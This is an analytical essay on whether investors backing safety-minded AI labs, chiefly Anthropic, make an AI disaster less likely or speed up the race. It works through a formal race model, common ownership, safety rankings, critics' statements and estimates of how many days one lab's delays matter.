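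Tallinn has backed more than one team, but there is no record of him owning part of two leading labs at the same time. Google bought his DeepMind shares in 2014, and he first invested in Anthropic in 2021.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill, called its capability, between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

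A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But disaster also becomes more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, they choose full safety.

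The values in the table come from formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three levels of knowledge, with *µ* set to 1. At that value, if the most skilled team possible took every precaution and an unskilled team took none, the two would tie.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
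| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' strength, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, while a team that knows nothing about its own strength has no special reason to. When every team knows how strong all the teams are, the best team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

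### What the model implies for an investor

In the model, funding a new team usually raises the risk of disaster. With enmity at 1 and no information, a third team raises it from 50% to 67%. The exception is when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 10, a third team then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat two others than one. Nobody knows which case is closer to real AI development, but in the exceptional case the risk is small even with two teams.

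Anthropic's backers could object that they were funding an unusually careful team, which the model leaves out because its teams all have the same values. Suppose a third team always takes every precaution, and its rivals know this. With *µ* and enmity at 1 and no other information, the careful team wins only about 4% of the time. The other two lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48 in response, and the overall risk stays at almost exactly 50%. If the careful team also has a head start equal to half the range of capability, it wins 23% of the time and the risk falls to 47%. With a head start equal to the whole range, it wins 60% of the time and the risk falls to 29%. In this version, backing a careful team does little good unless it gets far ahead, and its rivals undo some of the benefit by taking more risks to keep up.

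It also matters which team the investor helps. When all the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. Funding the leader therefore makes the race safer by widening its lead, and funding the team in second place does the opposite. Anthropic started as a newcomer, but by September 2026 it and OpenAI made the most capable AI systems, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). If the early investors helped Anthropic catch up, they helped create a close race, which is the dangerous kind in this model. They could still have made the outcome safer if Anthropic then pulled well ahead, or if it is so much more careful than OpenAI that the model's assumption of equal values is badly wrong.

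An investor who is close to two labs can affect both the enmity between them and what they know about each other. Two labs with an enmity of 1 and no information about each other face a risk of 50%. If the investor builds enough trust to halve the enmity and keeps each lab's secrets, the risk falls to zero. If the investor builds the same trust but tells each lab everything about the other, the risk falls only to 42%. Sharing the secrets without building trust raises it to 67%. So an investor with friends at several labs should be discreet, though labs already learn a lot about each other from the products they release.

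In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Altman described the rivalry between labs as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. In the model, by contrast, the lack of information keeps the teams cautious. But the model leaves out the possibility that a lab overestimates its rivals and rushes unnecessarily, which is presumably part of what Altman had in mind.

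Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them. In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful front-runner, and keeping that promise would have a similar effect. Someone who held shares in both OpenAI and the front-runner would be well suited to argue for keeping it, since they would not lose out if the two merged.

People do not always behave like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it also increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The study found that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and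 attitudes to risk all drove unsafe choices. It sensibly recommends reducing competitive pressure, but every group faced the same degree of competition, so the experiment did not measure the effect of reducing it. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the careful team too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in a developer's own interest. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. The second point applies to an investor who funds a careful lab to help it win, because rivals see a fast competitor whatever the lab's motives are.

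### Owning part of every winner

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. A company that serves its shareholders should then give some weight, written *λ* (lambda), to its competitor's profit, because some of its shareholders receive part of that profit. If *λ* is 0, the company ignores its competitor's profit, and if *λ* is 1, it values a dollar of that profit as much as a dollar of its own.

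To find the weight that lab A puts on lab B's profit, multiply each shareholder's control over A by their share of B's profit, and add up the results. Then do the same with each shareholder's control over A and their share of A's profit, and divide the first total by the second. Suppose one investor holds 1% of both labs, a second person holds the other 99% of A, a third holds the other 99% of B, and control is proportional to shares. Then

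*λ* = (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001.

Lab A would give up a dollar of its own profit only if lab B gained about $10,000.

In the race model, a lab that puts this weight, *λ*, on its rival's success has an enmity of 1 − *λ*. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and no information, a *λ* of 0.0001 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 49.995%, a *λ* of 0.1 lowers it to 44%, and a *λ* of 0.5 lowers it to zero. Common ownership could therefore make disaster much less likely, but not when the common owner's stakes are as small as Tallinn prefers.

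A small common owner can have a large effect in the formula if nobody else owns much. Suppose that 99,000 people, each with 0.001%, own the remaining 99% of lab A, and that none of them owns any of lab B. The same 1% investor then gives lab A a *λ* of about 0.91, because the formula gives very little weight to shareholders who each have so little control and so little to gain. In reality, a 1% shareholder could hardly make lab A's managers value a rival's profit almost as much as their own lab's. The assumption about control is also wrong for Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the votes, so it is much closer to the first example.

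Several technology companies have far larger overlapping stakes than any safety-motivated investor. Google owns all of DeepMind and part of Anthropic, which gives it a reason to compete a little less fiercely. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic, for example, each dollar of Anthropic's profit would be worth 10 cents to Google. Anthropic has no such reason, because it owns no part of Google and Google's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes.

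Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs use, have both invested in OpenAI. In November 2025 they also announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. At the price of Anthropic's next funding round, $15 billion would have bought about 4% of the company. As part of the deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

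For these two companies, sales to the labs probably matter more than the shares. An owner of 2% of Anthropic gets 2 cents of each extra dollar of its profit, while a supplier keeps whatever is left after costs from each dollar Anthropic spends with it. A supplier with shares in every lab doesn't need to care which one wins, but it does well when they all spend heavily, and they would buy less computing power if they agreed to slow down. In the race model, an owner who is indifferent between winners makes everyone safer, but that result depends on the model having no chip sellers.

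Business ties can link companies whose leaders dislike each other. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is renting its Colossus data centre to Anthropic to train Claude. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has often called Anthropic "Misanthropic". The deal gives SpaceX an interest in Anthropic's ability to pay, but it also gives a competitor the computing power to go faster.

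The rivalry softened somewhat in September 2026, but shared shareholders had no visible part in it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In an essay published days later, Amodei urged companies to "pace the frontier" and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman wrote shortly afterwards that OpenAI would do the same, NPR reported. OpenAI's representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both under pressure from politicians and the public after the hacking incidents they had disclosed in July.

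### Is Anthropic more careful than its rivals?

Helping a careful team makes AI safer only if the team stays careful once it is in front. The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety, grading nine of them. Anthropic came first in the summer of 2026 with a C+ and led in five of six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, which the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes to a broader set of tests and more work with outside testers. xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral failed.

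Favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. Tallinn co-founded the institute and owns Anthropic shares, but the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly urged people not to buy them. A more serious weakness is that the grades are based on public documents and information from the companies themselves. They show which lab has better policies and disclosures, but are only indirect evidence of which is less likely to lose control of a system.

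A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its priorities than its publications are. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that could use its hacking capabilities to defend their software. Amodei later said that delaying the Mythos models had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. A company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to do this, unless it feared being blamed for an attack. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it.

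The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to judge. He said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

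A delay in training also costs less at first than holding back a finished product. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing, so it still had its latest work to sell. An OpenAI spokesperson had told the Associated Press in September that OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most advanced models. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is more willing to do so than OpenAI, its main rival.

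According to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. In the same report, Amodei compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles per hour, had been going 60 and now chose to go 90.

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is its February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. The revision dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if competitors carried on. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially raise the risk of a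 catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a reversal. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That argument may well be right, but the same reasoning leads every team in the race model to cut its precautions. The old policy resembled the team that takes full precautions whatever its rivals do, while the new one resembles the leader whose safety depends on the size of its lead. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how looser commitments can speed up development, which in turn gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

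Anthropic's new policy offers some reassurance to investors who wanted a careful team in front, because it says the company would consider slowing down if it were leading. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading and whether the risk is high enough. In a close race, it could avoid a delay by judging that it was not ahead.

### Winning the race or setting an example

Besides arguing that a careful lab must win, Anthropic speaks of a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good practices attractive and its rivals copy them. Amodei described one way this works in his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more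 interested in the practice.

Altman's quick promise to let evaluators into OpenAI fits this account, though both companies had other reasons to act that month. Companies can also copy bad examples. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

If Anthropic makes AI safer mainly by setting an example, it may not need to be first. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, listed actions that worried him, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and the comment "you can't do safety from second place", which he attributes to Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these were real but suspects that circumstances forced several of them. He also takes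 the November essay as a concession that a company can run a race to the top from second or joint first place. That would weaken the case for helping Anthropic to lead. The company would still need to be large enough for recruits and rivals to notice, and investors supply part of the money for that.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement attacking the idea that Anthropic is the careful team. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.

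According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center made three more specific charges, including that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. The prospectus supports this charge, since it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next (Mint, *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*). The center also objects that Anthropic weakened its scaling policy, which is a matter of record.

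The center's remaining charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety laws, is more debatable. Exame notes that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill, and then said the bill would probably do more good than harm, without formally endorsing it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The following year, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, a California law that makes companies disclose their safety practices. The center responds that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

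Some of the signatories are close to the investors who hoped to make AI safer by funding it. Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute with people Tallinn has worked with for years. Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture, one of Metaplanet's holdings. Oliver Hart, the economist who modelled shareholder voting with Broccardo and Zingales, also signed. Tallinn is not on the published list.

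Others signed for different reasons. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, mainly worries that Anthropic will use safety rules to hold back its competitors, according to Dellinger. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival, before leaving to start an investment firm focused on safety research. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the wording too strong and did not sign. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that several safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding. Nobody can check that claim without knowing which groups he meant.

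The statement's objection is that Anthropic is running the same race as its rivals but is the only one that presents itself as a safety company. It contains no claim that any other lab is safer, so a reader could agree with all of it and still think Anthropic is the least dangerous of the leading developers.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Ten days later, in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a spokesperson defended the company in general terms but did not address the statement itself. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to show that it was possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision.

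Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building dangerous AI first and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it does, while a reckless rival has a 10% chance of being first and a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it is. Anthropic then accounts for 12 percentage points of risk and the rival for 5. Replacing Anthropic with the rival would make things worse, so an investor should compare what each lab would do if it won.

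Coxon made that comparison from experience. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. He thought that people at Anthropic fully understand the stakes, but that the company is caught in a race to finish first because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. This supports the investors' judgement of which team cares more, but suggests that caring has not been enough to slow Anthropic down.

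How much the choice of team matters depends on how hard the safety problem is. thezvi considers Anthropic a good company to have in front if its current methods can solve the problem with enough care and competence. If they can't, even the most careful lab will fail. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has written that the company does not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute and another signatory, told Exame that if he is right, no one will survive, whichever company gets there first. He wants the United States and China to set up international supervision of the most advanced chips so that no company can go ahead alone.

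## Does this kind of investing speed up the race?

When Anthropic was starting up, Tallinn worried that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could make all the labs move faster. In 2023 he still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he told Semafor that it was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and he was not sure anyone should be.

If nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman system, safety researchers need time more than anything else. An investor who brings such a system six months closer leaves them that much less time to learn how to control it.

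### How buying shares could speed things up

The most obvious way investing can speed up the race is by giving a lab more money. Labs spend much of what they raise on computing power, and more computing power lets them train larger models sooner. An investment has this effect only to the extent that it adds to what the lab would have raised anyway. For a single buyer in Anthropic's Series A, the added money was probably a tenth of the investment or less.

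A new lab can also make its rivals hurry. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that in mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. This confused some of them, because the company had spent the year preparing a stronger model, GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that rumours had been circulating at OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring but was holding it back, a decision for which Tallinn praised the company. If the rumours prompted OpenAI's order, Anthropic helped set off the AI boom without releasing its chatbot.

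OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT probably did not bring the AI boom forward by much. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so if GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, the boom started about fifteen weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

A reputation for safety also attracts talent. Tallinn told Hsu that many gifted researchers take the risks of AI seriously and do not want to work for a leader who dismisses those risks. He suspects this is partly why Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, ended up paying billions to recruit AI staff. By the same logic, a lab trusted on safety can hire for less. Whether this speeds up AI depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic helps one lab and hurts the other, but someone who would not otherwise have joined a lab adds to the labs' combined workforce.

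Finally, rivals copy techniques and products. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They wanted a way to teach machines human values, but the method also made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Tallinn acknowledges that much technical safety research has helped make AI more capable. Products spread just as easily. Inside Retail quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, as saying that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI following soon, "and vice versa".

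### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen gave the most detailed version of the objection in a 2025 essay. He argues that Anthropic's early researchers acted as "moderate accelerationists", who sped up AI while giving flawed reasons for thinking this made it safer. He says the essay is not a balanced analysis.

Much of it concerns what these researchers did at OpenAI, and it relies heavily on Hao's book about the company, *Empire of AI* (2025). Amodei co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. His teams also found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). For GPT-3, Amodei proposed using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once,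 when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, to leave time to make it safe.

OpenAI started offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, against Amodei's wishes. His team had already published the scaling laws in January, and four of the people on that paper later helped found Anthropic. Ellen argues that a group that wanted to stay ahead so it could be careful should not have told competitors how to catch up. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same.

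The evidence for this part of the essay is good, because it is mostly published papers and named decisions. But it is about work that Anthropic's investors did not pay for. Tallinn bought his shares in 2021, when GPT-3 already existed. Someone could accept all of Ellen's account of the OpenAI years and still think that funding Anthropic made little difference to the speed of AI. Or they could think that investors should have foreseen from the founders' record what the new lab would do.

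Ellen also accuses the founders of starting a competitor and then competing on capability. One of them told Hao that they felt "on a clock" because the scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had released Claude only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's pitch to investors included a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

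Anthropic then released products that ChatGPT could not match. In July 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release a system that operated a computer by itself, though it worked poorly. Ellen concedes that none of these releases went far beyond what rivals could do and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI, but he still considers Anthropic reckless.

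A commenter on the essay recalled that Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's investors, sincerely believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Several Anthropic employees told the commenter that this had never been a commitment, only a priority at the time. If this second-hand account is true, Moskovitz invested partly because of a promise that Anthropic did not think it had made.

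Ellen also describes how Anthropic became more commercial, taking $8 billion from Amazon, partnering with the defence contractor Palantir in 2024 and winning a $200 million US defence contract in 2025. These deals gave the company more money for larger models, and Amodei admitted in a leaked memo that investors can gain "soft power" by suggesting they may provide more funding. But the deals came years after the early investors had bought in, and Ellen does not estimate how much they sped up the race.

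### What his critics replied

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's facts were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He said he had written down in advance what would make him quit, and that he would have left years earlier if he had agreed with Ellen. An insider's willingness to stay is some evidence for his view, but he did not say which facts he thought were wrong, and part of his reasoning relied on information he could not share.

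Another commenter thought Ellen overvalued delay. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 200 of them worry about extinction. If those 200 refuse to work there, the lab might lose a few weeks while it replaces them, and then nobody inside would care about the danger. The commenter thought the delay mattered much less than having worried people present when the lab makes its decisions. This is a good argument if those people can change what the lab does. It applies less well to investors, because outsiders have seen little sign of shareholders changing a lab's decisions.

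The same commenter argued that starting early makes the later stages safer. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year whatever the labs do, a team that waits two years before building large models can start with four times as many chips. It then skips the intermediate models, and society faces a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of a gradual rise. Researchers call this stock of unused computing power a hardware overhang. Christiano has written that in hindsight the effect seemed real. He guessed that it mattered more than all the extra safety research slower progress would have allowed.

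Ellen replied that the number of chips is not fixed. When labs want more, Nvidia makes more and Microsoft builds more data centres, so using up one overhang helps to create the next. But he admitted that he did not know how to model this soundly.

Both are probably right, but about different years. In 2020 Microsoft could assemble 10,000 powerful chips when hardly anyone was training language models at that scale, so there was an overhang to use up. By 2026 companies were building data centres specifically for AI, on a scale nobody would have paid for without the boom. The overhang is therefore a reasonable defence of building GPT-3, but a poor defence of expanding a lab now.

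### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

Ellen sees a repeating pattern. Founders who distrust an existing lab promise to be safer, and worried engineers and donors support them. The new lab then needs far more money, comes to depend on a technology giant, and loses its supporters' trust. Another group then leaves to start another lab.

Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, whose firm made the first major investment. Tallinn told Hsu that he took part in "crazy-sounding startups" in those years, which suggests that DeepMind had a harder time finding ordinary investors than Anthropic did a decade later. Early backers may therefore have mattered more to DeepMind, though Tallinn was not one of the first.

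OpenAI started in 2015 with backing from Musk, Thiel and Reid Hoffman, according to Fortune. Musk had owned shares in DeepMind, as had Thiel's firm, but he still saw enough to distrust Google's control of DeepMind, and he was rich enough to fund an alternative. This is a danger of buying shares to monitor a lab, because an investor who dislikes what he sees may start another one.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant helped OpenAI through its early years. It made up nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received, which OpenAI later disclosed came to about $130 million, far less than donors had first pledged. Ellen thinks the grant kept OpenAI going after Musk left and made the lab respectable to sceptical safety researchers. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded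 him just enough for the deal to go through.

The split that produced Anthropic began among OpenAI's staff. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said his group did not feel OpenAI's leaders were taking safety seriously. Benjamin Mann, who left with him, says in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) that safety "wasn't the top priority there". Hao adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed, and that several of the group believed Altman had manipulated them. None of these reasons involved an investor. Tallinn contacted Amodei after hearing he was leaving, so he did not prompt the split, though he could have made the new company easier to start.

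Musk founded another rival, xAI, in March 2023, a few days before Anthropic first released Claude. He almost certainly wasn't reacting to Claude, though he may have been reacting to ChatGPT.

Tallinn told Hsu that this succession of labs ruined Hassabis's plan to build a lead and use it to work on safety. People and ideas moved so easily between OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other labs that none stayed far ahead, and any lab that slowed down alone would have dropped out of the race. Tallinn had therefore helped to fund two companies whose strategies interfered with each other.

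Researchers made most of the decisions in this history. Among funders who gave money because they were worried about AI, Musk probably did the most to speed up the race, by helping to create OpenAI. He and Open Philanthropy both donated to OpenAI, so their role is evidence against funding a new lab in general, but not specifically against buying shares in one.

### Minutes of spending

In April 2026 Tallinn estimated that spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, was roughly $1 trillion a year, and that spending on safety was under $1 billion. A trillion dollars a year is about $114 million an hour. The table shows how long the industry would take, at that rate, to spend some of the sums supplied by investors and donors worried about AI.

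| Money | Amount | Time at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 16 minutes |
| Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, as Forbes estimates it | $60 million | 32 minutes |
| The whole of Anthropic's Series A, 2021 | $124 million | 65 minutes |
| Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic, 2022 | $500 million | 4 hours 23 minutes |

This comparison makes the investments look trivial because it sets early money against a much later and larger industry. Together, the Series A and the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came to 70% of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019. That much money can matter a great deal when only a few companies are trying to build the technology.

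The comparison is fair for new purchases. Someone who bought $60 million of new shares from a leading lab in 2026 would have added the equivalent of at most half an hour of the industry's spending, and less after subtracting the investment it displaced. Other events now have much larger effects. Tallinn told Hsu that the war in Iran had disrupted plans for data centres in the Middle East and energy supplies for data centres and chip factories.

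### How many days does one lab make a difference?

The most precise estimates concern Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group considers this estimate slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

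The delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

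*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two". Because both sets of figures come from one model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Funding Anthropic in its first year could still have mattered even if a six-week delay at a leading lab gains less than a week. Such a delay postpones one training run and leaves everything else at Anthropic in place. If Anthropic had never been founded, there would have been no Claude, no Mythos and no rumour at OpenAI in 2022, and rivals would have reacted differently over five years. However, those rivals would have had five years to make up for Anthropic's absence, whereas they have only weeks to respond to a delay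 in 2026. Amodei and his colleagues would also have spent those years working somewhere, quite possibly on the same models at OpenAI.

The gap between the labs roughly limits how much investing in one of them can directly speed up the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the front-runner disappeared, another company would reach the same point a few months later. This assumes the others would have gone just as fast without a competitor to chase, and the objection is that they wouldn't have.

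An investor's contribution to speeding up the race depends on how much the lab's existence shortened it and how much the investor raised the chance that the lab would exist and succeed. Nobody has measured either number, so the table multiplies them for a range of guesses.

| Rise in the chance that the lab succeeds | If the lab cost 1 month | If it cost 6 months | If it cost 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
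| 1 percentage point | 0.3 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 10 percentage points | 3 days | 18 days | 73 days |
| 50 percentage points | 15 days | 91 days | 365 days |

If Tallinn is right that the founders could easily have found other money, he belongs in the top row. As the lead investor, he may belong nearer the middle. The bottom row covers everyone who supported Anthropic out of worry about AI, including the engineers who joined it. It shows why Ellen cares more about the group than about any one shareholder. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but he gives no figure for Anthropic alone.

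### Would it have happened anyway?

Supporters of the labs reply that AI would have advanced nearly as fast without those labs. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has argued that many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He thinks that if everyone who was concerned left the field, the rest would eagerly take their place and progress would slow only slightly. He rejects the idea that the labs are all trapped in a race they would like to leave.

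Hao's history gives reasons for doubt. Google invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, urged the company's leaders to pool its computing power for one giant model, but they still declined after GPT-3 came out. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received $1 billion for the technology without a clear idea of what it was for. At Google, at Meta and in China, the money came only after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted the product.

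Hao's account shows that companies were slow to spend, but not that they lacked the ability. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT and before Anthropic had released anything, Google announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI's early work looks hard to replace, since PaLM followed its example, but Anthropic's looks much easier to replace, because by then at least two larger companies could build similar models.

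Better evidence could settle more of this question. OpenAI's internal messages from November 2022 would show whether fear of Anthropic caused the rush to release ChatGPT. Offers from venture capitalists in early 2021, if any exist, would show whether Anthropic needed Tallinn's money. Rivals' computing budgets would support Ellen if they jumped only after major Claude releases, and Karnofsky if they rose steadily.

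Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. How quickly competitors matched it is another test of whether investing in Anthropic sped up the race. If they took only weeks, Anthropic was not speeding it up much. If they took several months, the world would have reached that level later without Anthropic, and its early investors share some responsibility for how soon it came. Amodei's own description of a "several-month model lead" suggests that competitors needed months, at least for that model.

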